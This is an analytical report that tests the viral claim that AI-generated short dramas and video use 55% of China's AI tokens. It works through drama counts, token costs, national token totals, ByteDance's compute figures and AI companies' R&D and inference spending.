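The commonly quoted "74%" is the association's figure for the first half of the year, rounded down. That figure and the regulator's 94% can't both be right under the same definitions. If AI made over 94% of 550,000 titles, fewer than 33,000 were made without it, but the association counted 86,000 live-action titles in the second quarter alone.

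In *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year*, an article for the newsletter China AI Dispatch, Yuzu Xu (2026) suspects that the association's "live-action" category contains tens of thousands of comic dramas that the regulator counts as AI. Moving 80,000 titles from live-action to AI would raise the AI share for the first half to 97%. The timing is a problem, though, because the association's 367,000 titles to June leave only 63,000 for July and August in the regulator's count, or about 32,000 a month. Output would have had to fall to that level from 80,000 a month in the second quarter, then recover to about 60,000 in September and October.

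A simpler explanation may be that the regulator leaves most of those 86,000 titles out of its total. If it leaves out 80,000, the AI share for the first half is 96%, and July and August have about 72,000 new titles a month, much closer to the months that followed. The 86,000 is also hard to believe as a count of newly filmed dramas, because it would mean over 900 a day, far more than in 2025, at a time when actors in Hengdian could not find work. The association may have included old dramas that platforms rereleased. Neither body appears to have published a definition that would settle this.

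The number of AI dramas matters more for the token question than their share, and it is less uncertain. It was about 275,000 in the first half if the association classified them correctly, or about 355,000 if Yuzu Xu is right. Neither figure accounts for the dramas' length. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, which has 1,000 episodes, presumably counts as one title, or perhaps ten, one for each season.

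The reported growth is less reliable. The regulator said the ten-month total was 17 times the total for all of 2025, which implies about 32,000 titles that year. But Douyin alone released 37,583 comic dramas in 2025, according to a data service cited in Securities Times' *AI漫剧市场大爆发 上市公司争相掘金*. So the regulator's 2025 figure must omit many comic dramas, and if its 2026 figure includes them, the true growth was well below seventeenfold. More than 30,000 of Douyin's comic dramas came out in the second half of 2025, so the boom began before Seedance 2.0.

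### What people watch and what pays

Few of these dramas find a large audience. 杨 reports that Douyin gained 221,900 new AI dramas in the first half of 2026, of which 1,055 (0.48%) passed 100 million plays. These figures cover only titles native to Douyin. AI dramas there gained 515.7 billion plays in those six months. The 1,055 hits had at least 105.5 billion plays between them, so they probably accounted for a fifth or more of the total.

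Huang Qiang of Kunlun Tech gave a similar figure for the whole country, about 2,450 hits among 490,000 dramas in nine months. This may not be independent evidence, because 2,450 is exactly 0.5% of 490,000 and someone may have calculated it from a rate like Douyin's.

The claim that AI dramas drew only 4% of "core plays" in the first quarter comes from a China Economic Net commentary citing the association's guide for that quarter. Yuzu Xu could not find the guide or a definition of "core plays", and treats the 4% as an order of magnitude. Figures from DataEye, a Chinese analytics firm, suggest a similar share. Around the Spring Festival in February, live-action dramas had 25 times as many plays as AI dramas, although there were 50 times as many AI dramas. If those were the only two categories, AI dramas had 1/26 of all plays, or just under 4%.

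That share is probably out of date, because much of the first quarter fell before or just after the release of Seedance 2.0. AI dramas on Douyin gained 155.8 billion plays in June, 30% of their total for the first half of the year.

DataEye is also the source of the claim that 98.7% of AI dramas lose money. According to Xinhua, DataEye assumes that a drama breaks even at 50 million plays, which only 1.3% of AI dramas reach. It did not examine producers' accounts. A single threshold is a crude test because production costs vary so much, and so does income per play. Platforms pay by viewing time and adjust the rate for the type of drama and the rights they receive.

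Two reported cases suggest how much revenue per play varies. DoNews reports that one drama earned 390,000 yuan from 160 million plays, or 24 yuan per 10,000 plays. Wang mentions another that earned 45 yuan from 60,000 plays, or 7.5 yuan per 10,000. At the lower rate, 50 million plays bring in 37,500 yuan, about the cost of a mass-produced 100-minute drama, so DataEye's threshold is reasonable for that kind of work. At the higher rate, such a drama would break even at 17 million plays. *Guixu* would need 80 million plays at the higher rate, or over 250 million at the lower one, to cover its compute costs alone. It had passed 100 million plays by August. At that point its only income was a share of platform revenue, and Jiang was covering other costs with advertising income from his social media accounts.

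The 98.7% figure is a fair sign that most AI dramas lose money, but the exact number means little. It also concerns titles rather than companies. A contractor paid by the minute can profit from a drama that nobody watches, and making the drama uses the same number of tokens whether or not anyone watches it.

DataEye estimates that AI short dramas brought in over 22 billion yuan from January to May and forecasts 40 billion for the year. The forecast looks cautious, because 22 billion in five months is nearly 53 billion a year. DataEye研究院's *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* (2026) had forecast 121 billion yuan for all short and comic dramas in 2026. Based on the two forecasts, AI dramas would bring in about a third of the money, although they make up the great majority of titles.

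Little of that money is available for compute. Wang says advertising to attract viewers takes about 70 yuan of every 100 in turnover, and DataEye puts the share at 60% to 80% for AI dramas sold overseas, according to Yicai Global's *AI Squeezes Profit Margins at Chinese Short Drama Makers* (2026). If DataEye's 40 billion yuan is the same kind of turnover, a 70% share would leave about 12 billion for everything else, including platforms' fees, wages and video generation.

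## Whether the 55% can be reproduced

The available figures do not reproduce 55% for short dramas. The most detailed published estimate is 7.4% of China's tokens, and most reasonable changes to its assumptions lower that share. All generated video together might reach 55%, but only if users paid nothing, or far less than the list price, for most of it.

The 55% is the number of tokens that short dramas and other generated video used in China over some period, divided by the number that China used for everything in that period. ChineseAll published neither number, so anyone checking the percentage has to estimate both.

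### The ChinaTalk estimate

Qian estimated the share for short dramas alone, using the regulator's count of new titles from January to August 2026. With the intermediate figures filled in, the steps are:

- Finished footage: 430,000 dramas × 200 minutes = 86 million minutes, or 5.16 billion seconds
- Tokens in the finished footage at 1080p: 5.16 billion × 48,600 = about 251 trillion
- Tokens including discarded footage: 251 trillion × 10 = about 2,500 trillion
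- All tokens used in China: 140 trillion a day × 243 days = about 34,000 trillion
- Share: 2,500 ÷ 34,000 = 7.4%

ByteDance's billing formula gives the number of tokens per second of video, and a producer's experience is consistent with it. Liu Qiao, who runs an AI drama company in Guiyang, said in CCTV's *按需用、可计价 词元消费时代全面来临* (2026) that a second of 1080p video takes roughly 50,000 tokens.

Qian chose generous values for the other inputs. Qian treated every new short drama as entirely AI-made, although the regulator's figure was "over 90%", and assumed that each drama has 20 ten-minute episodes, or 200 minutes in total. The 60-episode drama a Hunan producer described to People's Daily runs 120 minutes.

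Some omissions make the total too low. The regulator's count presumably misses dramas that producers abandoned or released only abroad, and editing a clip uses more tokens than the result contains. Including these might double the total, but reaching 55% would require more than seven times Qian's figure.

At 140 trillion tokens a day, 55% of eight months' use is about 18,700 trillion tokens, or 75 times the number needed for the finished footage. To use that many, producers would have to discard 74 of every 75 clips, or about 99%. DoNews put the usual discard rate at 70% to 80%.

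Qian's period also extends past the date of the claim. ChineseAll gave its figures at the start of June, so they must describe an earlier period, such as the first quarter, when the industry association counted 122,000 new AI dramas. Under Qian's other assumptions, those dramas used about 710 trillion tokens. If March's daily rate was the quarter's highest, China used at most 12,600 trillion tokens in that quarter, and the dramas accounted for about 6% of the total.

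### Changing the assumptions

The table below changes Qian's inputs. One column keeps March's rate of 140 trillion tokens a day for all eight months. The other uses a later figure of 500 trillion a day for June. It assumes steady percentage growth from 100 trillion a day at the start of the year to 140 trillion in March, steady percentage growth again to 500 trillion in June, and no growth after that. This column totals about 74,000 trillion tokens for the eight months.

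| Assumption | Drama tokens (trillions) | Share at March's rate | Share with growth to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian's estimate | 2,500 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 100 minutes per drama | 1,250 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 720p picture | 1,100 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Five attempts per shot | 1,250 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 100 minutes, 720p and five attempts | 280 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| As many tokens per minute as *Guixu* | 3,700 | 11% | 5% |
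| Fifty attempts at every shot | 12,500 | 37% | 17% |

The combination of 100 minutes, 720p and five attempts is probably closest to a cheap mass-produced drama. *Guixu* is near the expensive end. At the price of Seedance 2.0, its compute budget would buy 43 million tokens per finished minute, while Qian allows 29 million. Even if all 430,000 dramas had been as demanding as *Guixu* and had run for 200 minutes each, they would have used only 11% of China's tokens at March's rate.

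The last row assumes that every shot in every drama takes as many attempts as the moving scroll in *Feiyaozai*, the worst reported case. Cheap contractors could not pay for that many attempts, and the result is still only 37%.

### What the national total counts

The denominator is less certain than it appears. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave the figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for March. An account of a digital-economy summit on the Fujian government's website (2026) gives the rest of the official series, which rises from just over 1 trillion a day at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of that year.

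Sources disagree about how many tokens China used per day in June. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*, a short item that Securities Times took from CCTV's finance channel on 27 August, put daily use at over 500 trillion. In September, 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026) repeated that figure. Neither item names the body that counted the tokens or explains what it counted. Yet on 31 August, CCTV put the June figure at nearly 175 trillion.

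CAICT, the state research institute, supports the higher number. Its October report on token services estimated about 500 trillion tokens a day in June, nearly four times the figure for December, according to The Paper's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). But all the reports of 500 trillion may repeat this one estimate. In November, speakers at a briefing for the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen still used March's 140 trillion, according to 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026). If 175 trillion is right, Qian's share falls only slightly, to 6.8%.

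Comparing the national totals with those of ByteDance's Doubao models raises a larger problem. 科技日报's *国产AI日均词元调用量激增* (2026) reported that Doubao passed 120 trillion tokens a day in March, after doubling in three months. By late August, the figure in circulation was 180 trillion. Subtracting Doubao from the national totals gives strange results:

| Tokens a day (trillions) | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
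|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 140 | 500 |
| Doubao | about 60 | 120 | 180 (reported in August) |
| All other providers | about 40 | 20 | 320 |

If these figures were comparable, the combined use of all other Chinese models, including those of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, would have fallen by half in three months and then grown sixteenfold in the next three. That is very unlikely, so the totals must count different things. ByteDance may include use inside its own apps that the National Data Administration leaves out, or the administration and CAICT may use different methods.

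Token totals can differ widely depending on what they cover, even within one company. *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (未尽研究, 2026) notes that Google has published two daily totals, about 28 trillion tokens for its API and about 107 trillion for all its products together. The article suggests that China's 500 trillion may similarly cover AI products in general as well as API calls.

It is also unclear whether the national total includes video tokens. Tan Dai, president of ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, attributed Doubao's growth mainly to the boom in AI video and to AI agents. This suggests that Doubao's total includes video tokens, in which case a national total that added up companies' own figures would include them too. An explainer on Huanqiu, *小词元撬动智能经济大市场* (2026), introduces the 140 trillion and then describes text, audio and video tokens together, but only to explain how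 models process information. It does not specify whether the 140 trillion includes all three.

If the 140 trillion doesn't include video, short dramas would need even more tokens to reach 55%. The 34,000 trillion tokens of the eight months would be the other 45%, so the dramas would have to add about 41,600 trillion, enough for 166 times their finished footage.

The government has not settled how to count tokens. Wang Wei, a department head at the National Data Administration's National Data Development Research Institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily in *对话国家数研院王威* (2026) that researchers were still working out a framework for token statistics. The institute plans to study how to build a system for monitoring tokens.

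### A spending test

Producers have to pay for most of the tokens they use, so the 55% can also be checked against their spending. The calculation below is a rough plausibility test, not a published estimate. It multiplies 55% of March's total by the 46 yuan per million tokens that ByteDance charges for Seedance 2.0.

- Tokens: 55% of 140 trillion = 77 trillion a day
- Cost: 77 million × 46 yuan = about 3.5 billion yuan a day
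- Cost over a year: about 1.3 trillion yuan

DataEye forecasts 40 billion yuan in revenue for AI short dramas in 2026, which would pay for eleven days of the video tokens that the 55% figure implies. An industry could not spend over thirty times its revenue on video tokens, even though producers can spend more than they earn for a time and most AI dramas probably lose money.

Cheaper models would lower the bill, but it would still exceed the forecast revenue. The fast version of Seedance Pro costs about 7 yuan per million tokens, which would bring the annual bill down to about 205 billion yuan, or five times the forecast revenue. Even if producers spent all 40 billion yuan of that revenue on tokens, and nothing on advertising or wages, the average price would have to be no more than 1.4 yuan per million tokens to cover the bill.

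Spending also suggests that Qian's 7.4% is too high. The 2,500 trillion tokens in that estimate would cost 115 billion yuan at Seedance 2.0's price. If producers spent the full 40 billion yuan on tokens at that price, they could buy about 870 trillion, or 1.7% of a year's use at March's rate.

A calculation from production costs gives a similar result. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, put the cost of a short drama made with AI at around 100,000 yuan. If the producers of all 430,000 dramas had spent the whole amount on Seedance 2.0, they would have bought about 935 trillion tokens, or 2.7% of Qian's national total.

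List prices are a poor guide to the whole market, though. The Paper reports that CAICT put the average price of Chinese models at 13.46 yuan in 2026, presumably per million tokens. At that price, 140 trillion tokens a day would cost nearly 690 billion yuan a year. But 未尽研究 gives annualised revenue of about $4 billion for ByteDance's model business, $1 billion for the Chinese model maker Zhipu and over $800 million for MiniMax, another Chinese model maker, which comes to about 42 billion yuan in total. Other companies' sales would add to this, but probably nowhere near enough to reach 690 billion.

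The most likely explanation is that nobody pays the list price for most of the tokens in the national total. Many come from free chatbots or from companies' use of their own models, and cached text costs very little. The spending test is therefore strong evidence about independent drama studios, which buy their tokens, but weaker evidence about clips people make for free in an app. It would also miss any dramas ByteDance made itself, since the company does not have to pay its own list price.

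### The best case for 55%

ChineseAll's 55% covers all video generation, not only short dramas. Qian estimates that dramas used about 10 trillion tokens a day, so other video would have to account for about 67 of the 77 trillion.

The full 77 trillion tokens would make about 710 million five-second clips a day at 720p. Gordon reports that the Doubao app had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February. Each of them would have had to make about seven clips a day to produce all the country's generated video. That seems high for ordinary users, but companies can generate clips in bulk, and longer or sharper clips take more tokens.

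China probably has enough chips to generate 77 trillion tokens of 1080p video a day if the models are efficient. At the speed ByteDance reported for Seedance 1.0, about 150,000 of NVIDIA's L20 chips could do it running day and night. ByteDance alone was planning to spend $23 billion on AI infrastructure, according to a Financial Times report that Gordon cites. That is more than $150,000 for each of those chips, far more than an L20 costs. But newer models may need more computation per token.

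Doubao's growth is also consistent with a large video share. Its daily use rose by about 60 trillion tokens in the three months to March. If all of that were video, it would be 43% of the national total, and video from other companies' models, such as Alibaba's, could have made up the rest of the 55%. But 科技日报 reports that Tan attributed the growth to agents as well as video, and agents can use many text tokens because they repeatedly search, reread their context and call other tools.

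ByteDance's revenue suggests that customers bought much less video than the 55% figure implies. If the whole $4 billion a year had come from Seedance 2.0 at its list price, it would have paid for 1.7 trillion tokens a day, about 1% of Doubao's 180 trillion. A 90% discount would raise that to 10%. A video share above half would require a very large amount of free or internal use, or far cheaper models.

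According to Qian, Huang Ying, a vice president at Runjian, told World Journal on 19 October that, from her perspective, more than 50% of tokens go to video generation. Runjian runs "token factories", data centres that sell access to AI models by the token. Huang said this was because people who use AI to make content are more active, and because images and video take much more computing than text. She said research and development falls far behind because it is mostly text.

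Huang's estimate gives the 55% some support, since a seller of tokens can see what its customers use. But token factories may attract an unusually large share of video work. APPSO describes one in Zhengzhou that plans to serve more than 3,000 companies connected with short dramas. Free chatbots such as Doubao run on their owners' systems, so their traffic would not appear in Runjian's accounts. Runjian also benefits when people think demand for tokens is high. Huang spoke four days after the claim went viral, so the published figure may have influenced her answer. Her estimate also covers all video, not short dramas alone.

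The 55% could also be right for a narrower market. If short dramas used 10 trillion tokens a day, as Qian's generous assumptions imply, they would make up 55% of a market of about 19 trillion. That is less than a seventh of the national total for March, but it is close to the roughly 22 trillion a day that 未尽研究 calculates OpenAI's API handled in April. Paid calls to a few Chinese cloud platforms might add up to a market of that size.

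### What would settle the share

Cloud companies could work out video's share more easily than that of dramas. Their logs record which model handled each request, so they can separate video tokens from text tokens. But the logs seldom show what a clip was for. APPSO adds that one drama may use separate models for text, images, video and speech. If these belong to different companies, no single company can see the whole production.

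Resellers make it harder to trace a clip to its use. When a studio buys video through a reseller or a token factory, ByteDance may see only the reseller's account. Even when a studio has its own account, the same team may make a drama and an advertisement on the same day, so sorting accounts by industry would count some advertisements as dramas.

It would help most if ByteDance published Doubao's tokens by type for a single month. Doubao is so large that this would narrow the range for the whole country, and the video share would be the upper limit on dramas' share of ByteDance's total. A national figure would also require the National Data Administration to state whether its total includes video, free apps and companies' internal use, and the other large platforms to count their tokens in the same way.

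Estimating the dramas' share would take two more pieces of data. The regulator could publish the total running time of new AI dramas as well as the number of titles. Researchers could collect token bills from a sample of studios, including both cheap contractors and makers of expensive series, and compare them with the minutes each studio released. The bills would include retakes and abandoned scenes, so researchers wouldn't have to guess how many attempts a shot takes.

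## How AI companies divide their compute

ByteDance, whose Seedance models dominate the market for AI short dramas, says that about 10% of its compute goes to training and running video models. This is the closest figure to a measured compute share in the October debate, but ByteDance has not defined "compute" or published the underlying data. The 15% for software development is a poor guide to how much compute goes to research, because most research compute produces no tokens for sale.

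### Capacity, use and work

APPSO separates three things that people call compute. Capacity is the number of operations per second that a company's installed chips, including idle ones, could do at full speed. Use is the time the chips spend on jobs, measured in GPU-hours. Work is the number of FLOPs they perform in that time.

Capacity can be far larger than use. APPSO cites a Reuters investigation that found utilisation of only 20% to 30% at some Chinese computing centres. GPU-hours are also only a loose guide to the amount of computation done, because a busy chip spends part of its time waiting for data. For example, ByteDance trained *Seaweed-7B* in 665,000 H100 hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that a similar chip sustains roughly 15% to 35% of its peak speed in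 this kind of training. At those rates, the Seaweed run took roughly 3.6 × 10^23 to 8.3 × 10^23 FLOPs.

The same company could therefore report quite different shares for video. Suppose a company has 1,000 identical chips and sets aside 100 for video. The video chips are busy 90% of the time because customers queue for video, while the others are busy 60% of the time. When busy, the video chips reach 45% of their peak speed, about what Delavande and colleagues estimated for Wan. The others reach 20%, because generating text leaves much of a chip's capacity unused.

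| Measure | Video | Everything else | Video's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (installed chips) | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Use (chips busy at an average moment) | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Work (equivalent chips at full speed) | 40.5 | 108 | 27% |

All three percentages would be true. If the video chips were an older type with a quarter of the speed, video would instead have 10% of the chips, under 3% of the capacity and about 9% of the work. Its share of spending would also be different, because older chips cost less.

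Such a mix of chips is realistic. ByteDance measured Seedance 1.0's speed on the L20, a relatively weak chip. Liu Zun, head of DataEye's research institute, says in China Newsweek's *国内超一半算力在造爽剧？豆包回应* (2026) that many stages of drama production run on mid-range and low-end chips.

### ByteDance's 10%

Liu Xing, head of public relations for Doubao, replied to the viral claim on Weibo on 19 October. Liu wrote that the compute data from "a certain company" was somewhat unreliable (有些不靠谱), and that only about 10% of ByteDance's total compute went to training and running video-generation models. Beijing News's *豆包辟谣“国内超一半算力在造爽剧”* (2026) and 王's *豆包刘星回应“国内超一半算力造爽剧”；MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线* (2026) quote the reply in identical words.

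ChineseAll had published a share of tokens, not of compute, so this is evidence against the October headlines rather than the June record. Both percentages could in principle be right. If half of ByteDance's compute and half of its video compute go to inference, video takes 10% of inference compute. It could then make up 55% of ByteDance's tokens only if a video token took about an eleventh as much compute as a text token. If inference is only a third of the total and all the video compute is inference, a video token would need to take only about a third as much compute as a text token. The timing of Seedance 1.0 on the L20 makes a ratio of one third possible, but one eleventh seems very unlikely.

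A reader commented under the post that video models use fewer tokens than language models, because language models take in so much text, especially when agents work through many rounds. According to Beijing News, Liu Xing replied that this was indeed so (确实如此). A brief reply in a comment thread is weak evidence, but Liu Xing's company handles more of these tokens than any other in China.

If the comment is right and was already true in March, the 55% figure is hard to reconcile with it. In that month, 55% of the national total was 77 trillion tokens a day. Less than half of Doubao's 120 trillion would have gone to video, so ByteDance would have supplied under 60 trillion of the 77 trillion. All other Chinese providers together accounted for the remaining 20 trillion tokens in the national total, and more than 17 trillion of those would have had to be video. This is only a rough check, because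 the national total and Doubao's may not be comparable.

The phrase "total compute" (总算力) is vague. Qian translates it as "computing capacity", but the Chinese could equally mean capacity, use or work. Liu Xing did not say what period the figure covers, or whether the total includes chips that ByteDance rents to cloud customers and chips used to recommend clips on Douyin and TikTok. If uses like these made up half of the total, video would account for 20% of the rest. It is also unclear whether "training" covers failed experiments and models that ByteDance never released.

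Changing one definition at a time leaves the 10% figure far below half, but changing two at once can bring it close. If the imaginary company used 500 of its chips for recommendations and cloud rental, and reported only the share of work done on the other 500, video's share would be 46%. Liu Xing's number therefore makes the claim of "half of compute" doubtful for ByteDance, but because the number comes without a definition, it doesn't rule out every version of the claim.

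ByteDance also had a motive for giving a low figure. 王 describes the reply as partly a strategic defence, meant to shift attention from entertainment to research and development. Eight days later, ByteDance's image and video service, Jimeng, launched a studio that takes short dramas from script to finished video, according to TechNode's *ByteDance launches AI studio for short-drama production* (2026). A company selling tools to drama producers would not want the public to see dramas as a waste of national resources. Still, Liu Xing made a specific statement under his own name about something ByteDance can measure, because its systems record which model each chip is running.

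A DoNews column on Kuaishou's third quarter puts Seedance's penetration of the short-drama industry at nearly 95%. If that meant Seedance generated nearly all drama footage, dramas could take little more than 10% of China's compute even if ByteDance ran every AI chip in the country. The real ceiling would be lower, because ByteDance runs only some of those chips and its 10% figure also covers ads, private users' clips and model training. But the 95% probably counts every studio that uses Seedance at all, and some of them must also use other models.

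A leading video model can easily be a small part of ByteDance's work, because the company's chatbot has far more users. China Newsweek reports that Doubao, the chatbot, had 227 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, and Jimeng, the video app, between 10 and 16 million.

ByteDance's share is not a reliable estimate of the national share. But if ByteDance had a quarter of China's AI compute, everyone else would have to devote an average of 63% of theirs to video for the national share to reach half. That seems far too high for a group that includes text-model developers, carmakers, banks and universities, even though some companies in it specialise in video.

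### Kuaishou and MiniMax

Kuaishou, the short-video platform that owns the video model Kling, reports its spending but not its compute share. It expects to spend 26 billion yuan on capital investment in 2026, more than twice the roughly 11 billion of 2025, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Most of this goes to compute for Kling and other large models. Kuaishou made most of the purchases in the first half of the year and now plans to rent more of Kling's compute. Rented chips usually count as running costs, so capital spending will become a worse measure of how much compute Kling uses.

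DoNews puts ByteDance's planned capital spending at about 200 billion yuan a year, nearly eight times Kuaishou's. If 10% of ByteDance's spending and all of Kuaishou's went to video, video would take 46 billion of the two companies' 226 billion yuan, or 20%. This calculation treats Kuaishou as a pure video company, although it isn't one, and assumes that video's share of ByteDance's spending equals its share of the company's compute. A national figure would need similar information from Alibaba, Tencent and the other large chip owners.

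MiniMax, which makes both text and video models, is a better comparison, although much smaller. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training run for its video model Hailuo 02 cost about $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. The $18 million would be roughly 40% of what MiniMax spent on final runs for its 2025 models. They consider the estimate reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue that year.

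Video's share at MiniMax also depends on which total it is measured against. The company spent $141 million on all research and development compute in the year to September 2025, and $18 million is 13% of that. The 13% excludes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo, so video's share was higher.

### What the 15% leaves out

ChineseAll's 15% refers to tokens that people used to write software. Some of that software serves research, such as a biologist's program for analysing an experiment or an AI developer's code for preparing a training run, but ChineseAll did not separate this work from commercial programming. Research that uses AI models without programming, such as asking a chatbot to summarise chemistry papers, would fall into the unexplained 6%, if anywhere.

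Most of the compute used for AI research doesn't produce tokens for sale. To train a language model, a developer runs a huge amount of text through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. The model processes every token of that text, but no customer requests or pays for this processing. Developers also do many small experiments before a large training run to find out which ideas work.

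Some research resembles inference. Developers have models write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software scores the answers, so the model has to generate a lot of text before it learns anything. These tokens take as much compute to generate as a customer's, but they stay inside the developer's systems. ChineseAll's "industry call data" would include them only if companies reported internal calls, and it is unclear which of the three categories they would belong to. Token sales also exclude scientific simulations and the open models that universities run on their own machines.

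The tokens an AI company sells may account for only a small share of its compute. According to Epoch AI, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) spent $183 million on research and development compute in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on inference. Even if Zhipu's customers had used every token for programming, those tokens would have accounted for only about 5% of its compute spending.

### Research and serving

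Epoch AI has estimated how four developers divide their compute. The percentages in the table are shares of spending, calculated from Epoch AI's figures. "R&D compute" covers final training runs, experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
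| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Zhipu, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The OpenAI estimate comes from documents that the company gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later described. The documents put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed two years, which implies that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. The guess has little effect on the R&D share, which would be 69% assuming one year and 77% assuming three.

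More importantly, the documents contain projections for the last quarter of 2024 and presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Including that spending would raise inference's share of the compute behind OpenAI's models.

The way OpenAI divided its compute soon changed. In 2025, its compute was split roughly equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One year's split is therefore a poor guide to the next year's, particularly when a company is gaining customers quickly.

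Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending less directly. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, and Epoch AI treated the other 60% of revenue as the cost of inference. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative, and they are already old. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $6.8 billion on R&D and inference compute in all of 2025.

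The Chinese figures have a firmer basis, because MiniMax and Zhipu had to publish detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's figure covers what it paid outside companies for R&D compute, and omits the cost of hardware it owns. But both companies have grown a great deal since. Zhipu's revenue was $27 million in the first half of 2025, and is now running at about $1 billion a year, some eighteen times the earlier annual rate. Serving its customers must take far more compute than it did then. Unless Zhipu's research spending has grown just as fast, the 95% figure is out of date.

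AI companies spend most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than final training runs, the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOPs in each final run, then converted the FLOPs to dollars using the chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed it sustains, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. They compared the result with the company's R&D compute spending over a matching year. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu. Adding up the cost of the final runs for China's released models would therefore leave out most of the compute used to develop them.

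Denain and Wu point out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find errors. Final runs therefore probably take a larger share of the FLOPs than of the spending.

These figures do not show how China as a whole divides its compute. MiniMax and Zhipu together spent about $360 million on R&D compute in the years that Denain and Wu examined, little more than 1% of the capital spending that DoNews attributes to ByteDance for a single year. ByteDance's division would be far more informative about the country, but Liu Xing's 10% does not show it, because that figure combines training with inference and covers only video models. Epoch AI's September 2026 survey of who uses AI chips covers five developers, all American.

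Complete figures for the leading developers would still leave out many users. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute is probably used outside the leading AI laboratories. OpenAI, which may have had the most compute of any developer at the end of 2025, used about 10% to 15% of the world total. If China is similar, much of its compute belongs to organisations that don't sell tokens or publish prospectuses.

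### Fundamental research in China

Nobody appears to have measured what share of China's compute goes to fundamental research, meaning research done without a particular product in mind. The R&D spending of companies such as MiniMax is a poor proxy for this share, since most of it probably goes to building products. Training a new version of Seedance counts as R&D even if the model's main customers make short dramas.

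Deloitte estimates that inference takes two thirds of AI compute, which leaves a third for training. If that held for China, training would take more than twice the 15% in the October headlines. But that third would include video models, shopping assistants and everything else companies train for profit, so it doesn't measure fundamental research either.

The share for fundamental research could well be below 15%, because universities and public institutes probably have far fewer AI chips than companies that spend tens of billions of yuan a year. ChineseAll's figures are not evidence for or against this.

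Any estimate would also depend on which machines it includes. A climate simulation on a national supercomputer is fundamental research by most definitions, but if it runs on ordinary processors, a count limited to AI chips would exclude it.

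## The comparison with the United States

The October claim also said that the United States spends 58% of its tokens on coding, research and business automation. Nobody has found a published source for the 58%. It may come from a study of one service, OpenRouter, where programming and technology together made up 58% of the use of OpenAI's models in late 2025. That figure covers customers worldwide and leaves out video. American companies earn far more from coding tools than from video, so some difference between the countries is real, but no one has measured it in tokens.

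### Where the 58% came from

NoNoise (降噪NoNoise), in *中美AI，输赢难道取决于短剧？* (2026), describes a social-media post that set the two percentages side by side on 10 October, three days before 三言财经's article. The post credited the American figure only to "public API token usage", without naming a study, a company or a period.

Shanghai Securities News' *谁在制造词元消耗对立* (2026) traced the figure through a chain of social-media accounts to a remark by an overseas blogger, but got no further. Chao News' *“美国搞科研、中国造爽剧”？这场对比从一开始就错了* (2026) reports the same result in almost the same words, so it may not have searched independently. Economic Daily's *莫因词元消耗一叶障目* (2026) criticizes the figure for having neither an original report nor a stated scope. DoNews' *“美国AI提生产力，中国AI造奶头乐”是伪命题吗？* found no such claim from the venture capital firm a16z or the research firms McKinsey and Gartner.

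NoNoise noticed a possible origin for the 58% figure in a study of more than 100 trillion tokens, published by OpenRouter and a16z in December 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming and technology each accounted for 29% of the tokens that OpenAI's models handled on OpenRouter late that year. The two shares add up to 58%, and OpenRouter's traffic fits the description "public API token usage".

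The match could still be a coincidence. "Technology" is not the same as research or business automation, and science made up under 15% of OpenAI's tokens in the study. If the blogger did use the study, choosing a different American company would have changed the result a lot. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of usage for Anthropic's models, while programming made up only about 18% for Google's.

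The CAICT report that later disappeared credited the 55% to a report by the brokerage Zhongtai Securities, but Shanghai Securities News could not find the figure there. Chao News found only a statement that tokens make up nearly half the production cost of AI dramas. In July, a note attributed to Zhongtai's media team gave the same 55% and 24%, but as shares of the tokens that business customers used for inference in the first half of 2026. When Shanghai Securities News asked Zhongtai where the data came from, the brokerage pointed to ChineseAll's June record.

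CAICT therefore did not measure the share itself, so its report does not confirm ChineseAll's figure. The July note's narrower scope would explain why chatbots barely appear in ChineseAll's breakdown. But the note came out after the June record, so its writer may just have reworded ChineseAll's claim.

### What OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter gives software developers a single connection to models from dozens of companies and records how many tokens each request uses. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026, 25 times as many as in the previous year. China would use that many in about 22 days at the official March rate of 140 trillion tokens a day.

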